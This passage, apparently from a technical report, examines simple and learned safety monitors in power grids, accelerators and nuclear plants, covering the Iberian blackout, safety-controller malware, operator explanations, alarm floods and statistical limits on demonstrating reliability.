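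Reading the rules one by one would have revealed the thresholds below the required level and the missing delays, but someone has to simulate the relays and the grid together to see what happens when one relay's trip raises the next relay's reading. A plant owner also has little reason to run that simulation. A false trip costs the owner a few hours' sales at most, while a missed overvoltage may ruin expensive equipment, so a low threshold makes sense for the owner even if it is bad for the grid.

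The grid-wide protection was also simple. When the frequency falls below set levels, relays disconnect groups of customers so that demand matches the remaining generation. The relays worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the main problem was voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, notes that such schemes can sometimes make overvoltage worse. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises their voltage.

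The panel found that the relays were one of several causes. Its simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some large conventional plants had provided less voltage control than the rules required. Operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and about 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was not connected when the voltage began its final rise. Earlier measures to reduce power swings had also raised the voltage.

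More complex relays probably would not have helped much. A neural network that measured only the local voltage would have had no more information about the other plants than a threshold relay had. The blackout is better evidence against choosing each plant's settings separately than against using thresholds.

The blackout also limits the claim that faults in simple monitors are easy to trace. Five months afterward, the panel still did not know why most of the later trips had happened, and several Spanish companies had not supplied good data. A trip caused by a one-line rule is easy to trace only if someone has recorded the rule's setting, its input and the time of the trip.

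### When someone attacks the monitor

A readable rule is easier to audit than an opaque one, but also easier for an attacker to anticipate. Anyone who knows that a monitor trips at 80 °C also knows that false readings below 80 °C will keep it from tripping. Hiding the rule inside a complex model gives only weak protection, since employees and suppliers may have access to the model. Paul and colleagues list model theft and evasion among the known attacks, and warn that attackers can also exploit the methods used to explain a model.

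An attacker may also replace the rule itself. According to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), attackers used malware in August 2017 against the controllers of a Saudi petrochemical refinery's safety instrumented system, a separate protective layer. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the malware altered the controllers' built-in software in memory and added its own instructions. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial security company Dragos, the malware made it possible to replace the safety logic without exploiting any inherent flaw in the product.

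A reviewer could have read and approved every threshold at the refinery without learning what the controllers were running. Simple rules are easier to understand, but their simplicity doesn't stop anyone from replacing them.

### Defences

Disconnecting the safety controllers from other networks makes an attack harder, but a contractor may still install an infected part, and an insider can still walk up to the machine. Researchers at the University of Bristol therefore treat this separation as one layer of defence and monitor the plant's sensor and actuator readings as the last layer.

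*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a test on data from a water-treatment testbed. A statistical method caught more attacks than a deep neural network but raised more false alarms. Each caught attacks that the other missed, and together they caught all but one of 41. As with the LHC's quench heaters, combining the methods caught more than either did alone, but it also combined their false alarms.

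Diverse sensors protect against both faults and attacks. With three thermometers, a monitor can use the middle reading so that one drifting thermometer does no harm. If they show 48, 68 and 69 °C, it uses 68 °C. But thermometers of the same make may drift together, so it is better to pair a thermometer with the heat calculation for the magnet, which relies on different measurements. An attacker would then have to falsify several measurements consistently, which is harder if their signals travel on separate wires.

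Plausibility checks compare sensor readings with what is physically possible. A large coil cannot cool by 30 °C in a tenth of a second, and a real measurement usually fluctuates a little, so a constant value is suspicious. The designer has to decide what happens when a check fails. Tripping is the cautious choice for a magnet that can safely stand idle, but on a grid it could start a cascading failure. A grid relay might instead switch to a second sensor and alert an operator.

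Change controls keep the running rule the same as the approved one. A second person approves each change, and a physical switch blocks reprogramming during normal operation. Technicians can also compare the program in the controller with the approved copy, although altered software might return a false copy. Altered software is less likely to pass an end-to-end test, in which a technician simulates a high temperature at the sensor and checks that the heating valve closes. Even this test can miss malicious code that waits for a later signal.

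A shared record of settings may be the most useful control on the grid. The panel recommends that grid operators check relay thresholds and minimum delays against what the grid needs, and investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. Red Eléctrica (2025) also asked for a review of overvoltage settings. Even small incidents are worth investigating, since the railway transformers disconnected almost an hour and a half before the blackout.

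Keeping relays separate from the network can make it harder to coordinate their settings. Someone has to travel to a disconnected relay to correct a bad threshold, and a country may have thousands of these relays. Remote access would make corrections faster, but an attacker who gained the same access could change many thresholds at once. One compromise is to let relays send out their settings and trip records over a one-way link but require a technician to make any change on site.

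## Whether explanations help operators and experts

Investigators, operators and designers have different questions and different amounts of time to answer them. A relay's trip record helps an investigator after a blackout, but it is no use to an operator who has to judge an alarm while it is sounding. A designer needs to find a monitor's errors before anyone relies on it. Advocates of readable models often treat these uses as one benefit.

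| Person | Time available | Question | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Weeks or months | For which readings will the monitor be wrong? | The whole rule, or many explanations checked against physics and other records |
| Operator | Seconds or minutes | Is this alarm real, and what should happen next? | The reading that caused the alarm, a check of its sensor and the time left |
| Investigator | Weeks or months | Why did the monitor trip, or fail to? | The exact version of the model, its inputs and their times |

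In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) make a similar distinction for nuclear plants. Operators need automation whose behaviour they can understand and predict, while owners and regulators must be able to find out why it failed. They also note that computer scientists first developed explanation methods for developers, not operators.

A readable rule does not help an operator who has never heard of it. In two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply, and a program called MCAS pushed the nose down. The program's rule was simple, and investigators could work out what it had done, but the pilots couldn't because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual and training, and nothing in the cockpit showed when it was acting.

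### Learning what a fault looks like

Obermair tested how well explanations teach people to recognize faults, using 73 students and researchers from CERN and Graz University of Technology. Each participant saw one of three styles of explanation, with two pictures of healthy signals and two of faulty ones, and then labelled 15 heartbeats and 15 artificial signals. One style used real examples from the data. The other two used prototypes, which are artificial signals meant to show only the typical features of a class.

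| Style of explanation | Heartbeats labelled correctly | Artificial signals labelled correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, new method | 75.8% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Real examples | 68.1% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Prototypes, older method | 64.3% | 70.1% | 67.2% |

These figures cover healthy signals as well as faults, so guessing would give about 50%, although the thesis describes them as the share of faults that people predicted. The older prototypes did worse than real examples because they looked too different from the real signals and misled people.

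The new prototypes' lead over real examples is less certain than the thesis suggests. The thesis reports margins of error of 2.2 to 2.4 points, but 2,190 answers divided among three groups would give margins of about 3 points. With these wider margins, the ranges for the new prototypes and the real examples overlap slightly. The new prototypes' lead over the older ones is much clearer.

The study had no group without explanations, and participants never had to decide whether a model's output was correct. It therefore compares ways of teaching a pattern, which is most relevant to a designer learning what a model classifies as a fault. It does not show that an explanation would help an operator reject a false alarm.

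### Seeing inside a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's formula improves decisions. They recruited 3,800 lay people for four experiments on pricing New York apartments, usually with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the formula, in which each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. Others saw only the predicted price. Both groups saw the same predictions, so any difference between them came from how the researchers presented the model.

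People who saw a short formula were better at guessing what price the model would predict for an apartment. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted the model's price.

To test whether people notice the formula's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which makes its price estimate far too high.

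| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people received a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

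Seeing inside the model did not improve decisions, and it sometimes made people worse at noticing a mistake, probably because the extra numbers distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms. This harm disappeared when people received a warning. The range check on a monitor's inputs, described earlier, could give a similar warning.

In the apartment-pricing study, having any model at all helped people price ordinary apartments but made them less accurate on an unusual one. This should worry designers of safety monitors, because dangerous conditions in a plant are usually unusual too. The result may not carry over to control-room operators, since an engineer who knows the plant might spot an odd reading more easily.

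The same paper also shows how transparency can help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the model's formula that it overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to invent an apartment it would get wrong. They point out that such a case would have been harder to find with an opaque model. Designers should look for inputs that a monitor will get wrong before installing it.

### In the control room

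Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three simulator studies with licensed nuclear crews, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, the displays showed how automatic controllers and protections were acting on individual components, and this seemed to improve the crews' performance. The benefit did not reappear in the third, where a program carried out whole procedures and had its own display.

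A simple trip resembles the protections in the first two studies, so these results favour simple monitors. But they do not show that the decision rule has to be readable, because a display could also show when a neural network trips a valve and which one.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, found that agent transparency tended to help overall, but its effects varied with the task and the type of automation.

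Operators may not want to know how a model works. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (2023), Walker, Agarwal and colleagues surveyed people at a nuclear conference about a maintenance tool. The answers suggested that people would act on the tool's recommendation without understanding the algorithm if it gave them enough other information. However, people's reported trust is weak evidence of what they will do. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the short visible formula but did not follow it more closely.

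Recent designs keep the first screen short and give reasons on request. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a module that shows the most likely diagnosis first and lets the operator open a list of alternatives, the measurements behind each one, a check for faulty sensors and the time left before the reactor trips. For power grids, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the choice to the operator. Both papers propose designs, but neither measures whether operators make better decisions with them.

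### Too many alarms

Industry guidance, including the American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191, treats about one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, as acceptable for one operator. An operator can manage at most about two every ten minutes, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. The monitor described earlier would alone produce 432 false alarms a day, nearly three times the acceptable total for one operator.

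Explanations take time to read. In an experiment with images, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) found that people spent a median of 17.4 seconds on an explanation with 8 concepts and 46.2 seconds on one with 32. They predicted the model's output correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only examples and took 11.6 seconds. If 60 alarms arrive in ten minutes, an operator has ten seconds for each, which is less time than people in the experiment spent on the examples alone.

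Operators also learn to ignore a readable alarm that sounds too often. Suppose that 49 out of 50 alarms from a magnet monitor are false, and each one displays "coil above 80 °C". The operator understands the message but can't use it to tell the real alarm from the false ones. Checking all 50 at two minutes each would take 100 minutes away from other work. Dismissing them all would be correct for 49 but would miss the real one, which could be disastrous. The remedy is to reduce false alarms, for example by having the monitor check the sensor before it sounds the alarm.

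Researchers who want to know whether explanations help must therefore separate their effect from that of having fewer alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, designed an experiment that allows this. They divided 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, into four equal groups in a simulated formaldehyde plant:

- The first group received all the alarms.
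- The second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms.
- The third had the filter and on-screen procedures.
- The fourth had both of these and advice from an AI system.

In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault causes an alarm flood, and for 18 minutes the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the filter, and comparing the last two isolates that of the AI advice. If a plant introduced all three aids at once, its staff could not tell which one had helped.

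Explaining the problem earlier can also relieve the operator. The AI panel in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) gives the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds. The operator then has more time to read the explanation, provided the prediction is right.

### Two explanations of one alarm

A post hoc explanation can mislead an operator even when the operator has enough time. Suppose an opaque model has learned to raise an alarm if either of two thermometers exceeds 80 °C, and both now read 90 °C. To explain the alarm, a second method replaces the readings with a normal value of 60 °C and records the output.

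| First thermometer | Second thermometer | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 90 °C | Yes |
| 60 °C | 90 °C | Yes |
| 90 °C | 60 °C | Yes |
| 60 °C | 60 °C | No |

When either of two thermometer readings is enough to trigger an alarm, replacing one reading at a time doesn't stop the alarm, so a method that works this way gives both thermometers an importance of zero. SHAP averages over every order of adding the readings and gives each thermometer half the credit. The two methods give different explanations of the same prediction, although both are calculated correctly.

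The zeros are also unfaithful, which means they misrepresent how the model works. They suggest that temperature had nothing to do with the alarm, even though the model uses only temperature. Replacing both readings together exposes the error, but with hundreds of inputs there are too many combinations to try. Some methods use random steps, and Obermair notes that their results can vary.

An explanation can look sensible without accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer. In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) explain a neural network that diagnoses nuclear plant faults from 391 measurements. Raw explanations may confuse operators, so the researchers keep only the causes that agree with how mass and energy flow through the plant. They also leave out evidence against the diagnosis.

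This makes the display easier to follow, but it could hide a serious error. Suppose the network diagnoses a leak mainly from an unrelated pump that happened to change speed in the simulated training runs. The filter would remove the pump, which a designer would want to see, and leave a few reasonable causes, so the diagnosis would look better founded to the operator than it is.

Despite these objections, experts can use an imperfect explanation as a lead. In the CERN cavity study, researchers checked SHAP's leads against other records. Another thesis had already linked one of them, fluctuations in the electron signal, to follow-up breakdowns. An explanation can also expose faulty data. If it shows that a model relies on a reading recorded after the fault, an expert can remove that reading and retrain the model, even if the exact importance scores are wrong.

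A false lead wastes some of an expert's time, but it may lead an operator to make the wrong decision about the plant. Experts may still accept an unfaithful explanation that agrees with what they already believe. Checking the explanation against other records protects them from this mistake.

### When there is no time to explain

The evidence most clearly supports designers' use of explanations, although it comes mainly from individual cases rather than controlled trials of designers. For operators, the evidence supports making simple protections visible and limiting the number of alarms, but it does not support showing them how a model works internally by default.

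Few experiments seem to have tested whether interpretable models help investigators, so the argument for using them rests mostly on logic. With a readable rule and a record of the inputs, an investigator can recalculate the decision by hand. An investigator can also rerun a neural network to reproduce its decision, but this requires the exact version that was running, so the plant has to archive every retrained version. Even then, the investigator still has to find out why the network made that decision.

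Explanations cannot help the operator during a fast automatic trip. ITER's mitigation system needs 30 milliseconds of warning, which is too short for a person to read a sentence. No one can overrule the monitor in that time, so the designer has to find its errors before the plant starts. In grid security assessment, operators have time to read the reason for a warning before they change the dispatch.

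## How much reliability can be demonstrated

If a monitor shuts down a plant faster than anyone can react, the owner needs evidence before the plant starts that the monitor works. The most direct evidence is a long series of test demands without a failure. Such testing can support modest reliability claims, but supporting the strictest ones would take longer than any plant will run, so engineers also have to argue from the monitor's design.

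### Counting tests without a failure

If a monitor fails on a random demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, subtract this from 1 to get the chance of at least one failure. To claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below p, an assessor needs a series so long that a monitor with exactly that failure probability would have only a 1% chance of passing it:

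(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.01 is about −4.6, so

n ≈ 4.6 / p

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Demands needed without a failure | Time needed at two demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 230 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2,300 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 23,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 230,000 years |

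Lowering the confidence from 99% to 95% reduces the number of tests needed by only about a third. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how plausible it was before the tests, so 99% confidence does not mean a 99% chance that the claim is true.

A single failure raises the number of tests required from 4.6/p to 6.6/p. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new program, and the old test results no longer apply to it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be another long run without failures.

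Repeated repairs also bring diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the 130th failure came after 12 times as much testing as the 40th, but the estimated time to the next failure was only 3.7 times as long. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest may take years to appear.

### Why real demands are too rare

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) gives an expected rate of about two demands a year on a nuclear reactor's protection system, which the table's last column uses. A perfect record on all 100 demands over a 50-year life would show with 99% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 22. Operators could pool failure-free records from 100 identical reactors and reach 1 in 1,000 after 23 years, but an unreliable monitor might fail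 in a real emergency during those years.

Some plants place demands on their safety systems much more often. The LHC's roughly 1,500 beam dumps between 2010 and 2013 would support a claim of about 1 failure in 330 demands, if all of them had been genuine demands and all had succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues define a demand as the plant's whole path from normal operation to shutdown, because successive readings during one accident are not independent. A monitor that decides 50 times a second therefore makes millions of decisions on a quiet day without a single demand. Those decisions are good evidence of how often the monitor trips falsely, but they provide no evidence of how often it misses real events.

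Testing takes even longer for functions that must work continuously. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

### What simulated demands can prove

Simulation removes the wait for real accidents. If each simulated accident takes a minute, 46,000 of them take 32 days. Butler and Finelli found that systems with rare inputs benefit most from fast tests. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing even to their one-in-a-billion requirement would take only about 16 days. They add that few real-time systems are this easy to test, since systems with rare inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone also has to check each answer.

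In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider this kind of testing credible down to about 1 in 10,000, provided that each kind of demand is as common in the tests as in real operation and the testers can reliably tell whether the monitor responded correctly.

The first condition is the harder one for rare accidents. Suppose one real demand in 1,000 comes from a pipe bursting just after the flow meter, the monitor misses every such case, and nobody thought to simulate it. The monitor could pass a million simulated demands and still fail on 1 in 1,000 real ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into a prediction for another, so more tests of the same kind would not show how reliable the monitor is in real use.

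Tests with simulated demands measure how often the program responds correctly to the readings it receives, and they can reveal coding and timing errors. They provide no information about faults such as a drifting thermometer or a stuck valve unless they include the real equipment.

Opinions differ on how much weight to give such numbers. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate SIL 4 software, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

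### A simple channel that may have no faults

A second, simpler channel can support a stronger claim than testing alone. Littlewood's work on the idea began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software, so it is at least believable that its design has no faults.

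Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that no design fault will ever make it miss a demand, however long it runs. (They leave out worn or broken parts, which engineers can analyse separately.) Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that the simple channel is imperfect. The plant is unprotected only if both channels fail, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

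P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The multiplication requires the two events to be independent. They are independent once p_A and p_B are known, because whether the simple channel is perfect is fixed by its design and does not change between demands. Learning that the channel is imperfect therefore does not help predict which demand will come next or whether the complex channel will fail on it.

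Two ordinary failure probabilities do not allow this step, because both channels face the same demand and some demands are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of all demands are hard. Each of two channels fails on 1% of the hard demands and never on the easy ones, so each has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these figures gives 1 in a million. But on a hard demand, both fail with probability 1% × 1%, and hard demands make up a tenth of the total, so the true figure is 1 in 100,000. The general formula is

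P(both fail) = p_A × p_B′ + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_B′ is the second channel's failure probability, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each channel fails on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the channels find the same demands difficult, and assessors seldom know it.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

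Testing cannot rule out shared failures in very reliable systems. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no shared failure. An assessor who then assumed the versions failed independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

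Suppose 4,600 tests of the complex channel support a failure probability (p_A) of 1 in 1,000 per demand, and the assessor puts the probability that the simple channel is imperfect (p_B) at 1 in 100. The chance that both channels fail on a demand is then at most 1 in 100,000. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole system would take 460,000 demands. The bound is cautious because it counts an imperfect simple channel as failing every time the complex one does.

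A similar bound applies when a monitor supervises a controller, as in Simplex. If the controller endangers the plant once in ten years and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the expected rate of missed dangers is at most one per 10,000 years, plus any caused by equipment the two share.

### How uncertainty weakens the claim

Assessors never know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two numbers may be related. For example, an assessor might give even odds to two possibilities:

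- The engineers understood the plant well, so p_A is 0.02% and p_B is 0.2%.
- They understood it badly, so p_A is 0.18% and p_B is 1.8%.

The averages are still 0.1% and 1%, but the average of the products is 1 in 61,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The estimate is worse because the high values occur together.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that both channels share a fault, such as a misunderstood requirement, and assuming that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

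C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

With C at 1 in 100,000, the total in the example is about 1 in 50,000. C sets a floor on the total, as shared causes do for voting channels. Even if p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1 in 100,000.

Another method, credited to Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 99% confident that p_A is below 1 in 1,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100, they can be 94% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100,000. It requires no assumption about how the doubts are related, but it doesn't show how high the failure probability might be in the remaining 6% of cases.

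The weakest number is p_B itself. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A track record would have to be very long. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is

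(n + 1) / (n + 2)

By this formula, a p_B of 1 in 100 would require 98 earlier monitors produced by the same method, all of them perfect, and nobody could be sure that they were.

Testing the simple channel helps less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues note that a long run without failures may mean that the channel is perfect or only that its faults are extremely rare. In the worst case, even an endless run would not raise confidence in perfection. They therefore propose a weaker claim, "quasi-perfection", meaning that the channel's failure probability is below some tiny value ε. If p_B is now the chance that the channel falls short of this, the bound is

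ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

With an ε of 1 in a million, the example comes to about 1 in 91,000, almost as good as before. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, it comes to only about 1 in 9,200. Demonstrating the smaller ε by testing alone would take 4.6 million demands.

### Does this work for a learned boundary?

A monitor can meet its specification and still check for the wrong condition. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor checked for faulty data in the aircraft's electronics and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible. The aircraft was stalling and did roll that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked as specified. They conclude that it makes no sense to call such a condition perfect. Like the complex channel, it has a reliability,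 because how well it indicates danger varies from one demand to the next.

This is a serious obstacle for learned monitors. Take the one-line density rule for fusion plasmas, set to catch 95% of density limits. Engineers could verify its code until the chance of a coding fault was 1 in 100, but the boundary would still miss 1 density limit in 20. If a complex predictor with a p_A of 1 in 1,000 runs beside it, both can fail in two ways:

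P(both fail) ≤ P(predictor fails and code is faulty) + P(predictor fails and boundary misses)

The first term is 1 in 100,000, as before. The second is the probability that the predictor and the boundary both have ordinary failures on the same plasma. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives 1 in 20,000, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. The probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the boundary missed every plasma that the predictor missed, and so added nothing to the predictor.

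Engineers can make a stronger case for the reliability of a threshold they derive from physics. The heater threshold of 86.5 °C assumes the fastest possible temperature rise, the longest delay and the largest sensor error. If these three assumptions hold, the monitor acts in time on every demand. An assessor can question each assumption separately. A boundary fitted to past events has no such argument to support it, even if it is just as simple. One solution is to use the learned boundary for early warning and a physical threshold as a backup.

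In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a possibly perfect learned model exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. They attribute this to missing specifications and the complexity of learning. A small decision tree avoids much of the complexity but not the missing specification, since designers who could fully specify danger would have little need to learn the boundary from data.

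### Checking every possible reading

Designers can often specify some of the dangerous conditions, and it is easy to check whether a small model trips under those conditions for every possible reading. For example, the five-leaf magnet tree failed the requirement to trip whenever the coil exceeds 80 °C. Testing this requirement takes only two checks, one for each leaf that keeps the magnet running, and they cover infinitely many combinations of readings.

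A linear rule is even quicker to check. The rule that trips when temperature minus flow exceeds 60 is least sensitive at the highest flow. With flows of up to 30 litres a minute, it may not trip until the coil passes 90 °C, so one calculation shows that it fails.

The work grows quickly when a model combines many parts:

| Model | Cases to check, at most |
|---|---|
| Linear rule | 1 |
| Tree, four questions deep | 16 leaves |
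| Four such trees added together, as at Belle II | 65,536 combinations of leaves |
| Forest of 100 trees, ten questions deep | About 10³⁰¹ combinations of leaves |
| Neural network with 100 hidden units | About 10³⁰ patterns of active units |

Many combinations are impossible, since a coil cannot be both above 80 °C and below 70 °C, and a good program skips them. Even so, the table shows that how hard a model is to verify depends more on its size than on its type. A computer can easily check the four Belle II trees together, although a person would struggle to read them. The large forest has far more cases to check than the network, even though each of its trees is a chain of simple questions.

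Engineers can test the finished device on every possible input if the monitor is very small. Two sensors with 4,096 possible readings each give about 16.8 million pairs, which take under five hours to test at 1,000 tests a second. Testing every input also catches errors from rounding or from translating the rule into machine code. With four sensors, the same test would take almost 9,000 years. A monitor with memory, such as one that waits for two alarms in a row, takes more work because engineers have to test it on sequences of readings.

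The network row applies to networks with units like those in the two-unit network that missed very hot coils. Each unit is either active or inactive, and an inactive unit outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active units, the whole network is a linear formula. The two-unit network has only three possible patterns, so checking three formulas is enough to find its fault.

Larger networks have too many patterns to check one by one. According to Bensalem and colleagues, verification methods can handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of varying inputs. The methods they discuss also check only local robustness, meaning that small changes to one known input do not change the answer. A proof that a network still trips when a 95 °C reading changes by one degree does not show that it trips at 120 °C.

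These limits matter less for a network with a few inputs and a few dozen units, because engineers may be able to verify it completely for a simple requirement. If a network that small is enough to monitor a plant, a verified one could be a better monitor than an unverified forest.

### Separate shutdown systems at Darlington

The Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario shows that protection can be separate and comparatively simple. Its two shutdown systems are isolated from each other and from the control system. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, report that the shutdown systems have 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for the control system.

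The shutdown systems need less software than the control system because their job is simpler. The control system continually adjusts a chain reaction to get the most power within safe limits. The shutdown systems mostly compare measurements such as pressure, temperature and coolant flow with fixed limits, plus some simple timing and calibration. Once a shutdown starts, it normally runs to the end, so the software needs little logic for cancelling it.

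Wassyng and colleagues argue that verification effort grows exponentially with a program's size. For a program as small as a shutdown system, engineers can prove mathematically that the design meets the requirements and that the code matches the design. For an integrated system, they would have to rely on testing alone, which has the limits described above.

The evidence that verification is feasible is stronger than the evidence about its cost. Wassyng and colleagues do not report how many hours the verification took or how many faults it found, so an operator cannot use their account to weigh its cost against its benefit. They expect separation to save money in the long run, because a simple safety system should need fewer corrections, but they give no figures. Even a simple shutdown system is much larger than a one-line threshold, and 40,000 lines of code can contain many mistakes.

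Some manufacturers want to relax the separation between safety and control systems. They want to let redundant systems communicate so that they need fewer parts, and some also want to connect plant management and billing software to the controls. Wassyng and colleagues object that this brings complexity back into the safety system without making the control system much simpler. They accept that full separation may be impossible in some systems, such as those that reconfigure themselves while running.

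At nuclear plants, the limits in the shutdown software come from elaborate computer analyses of possible accidents, and Wassyng and colleagues describe the correctness of that analysis software as a continuing research problem. Engineers can prove that a shutdown system correctly compares the pressure with its limit, but the limit depends on a program that is much harder to verify.

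## What standards and regulators ask of a learned monitor

An owner who wants a learned monitor to protect a plant usually has to present a safety case, which consists of a claim about what the monitor achieves, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. Standards describe the evidence an assessor should expect, and in some industries the law requires that evidence.

### A safety case for one threshold

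Take an invented accelerator with 50 identical copper cavities, each fed by its own source of high-power radio waves. About once a year in each cavity, gas builds up and an arc follows that can crack the ceramic window between cavity and source. A learning program studied 60 recorded build-ups and chose this rule for switching off the source:

trip if pressure > 1.1 × normal pressure

This is the rule from CERN's cavity study, but the evidence here is invented. The owner claims that the monitor cuts the power before the arc in at least 9 of 10 build-ups. That is a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 10, the least demanding end of SIL 1. The argument needs evidence on five points:

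- **Data.** The records cover every power setting in use and show the pressure rising before the arc. Engineers have compared the clocks of the pressure gauge and the arc detector to rule out a timing error.
- **Boundary.** The rule caught all of 50 further build-ups that the learning program had never seen. If these are typical, the engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5.8%.
- **Code.** Normal pressure is a fixed number that engineers set for each cavity at the start. A running average would rise during a slow leak and raise the limit with it. The rule therefore has one input, and engineers can test the finished device on all 4,096 readings that the gauge can produce.
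- **Hardware.** The gauge, the electronics and the switch rarely develop hidden faults, and technicians test them regularly.
- **Later changes.** A new type of cavity, gauge or power setting reopens the case, and a second person approves any change to the two stored numbers.

The hardware evidence comes down to a short calculation. If hidden faults occur λ times a year and technicians test the equipment every T years, a fault lasts on average for half the interval before someone finds it. The chance that the hardware is broken when a demand comes is therefore about

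λT / 2

With one hidden fault in 25 years and a test every year, this is 0.04 × 1 / 2, or 2%. Adding the boundary's 5.8% gives 7.8%, which is within the claim's 10% limit. Testing every two years would bring the total to 9.8%, and testing every three years would exceed the limit at 11.8%.

The weakest part of this claim is the data behind it. At CERN, part of the pressure rise may have followed the arc, and the rule tripped before only two of five breakdowns. The claim would fail on a result like that, however well the engineers had tested the code. The claim does not cover arcs that start without a gas build-up, so the owner needs other protection against them.

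### The same case for a neural network

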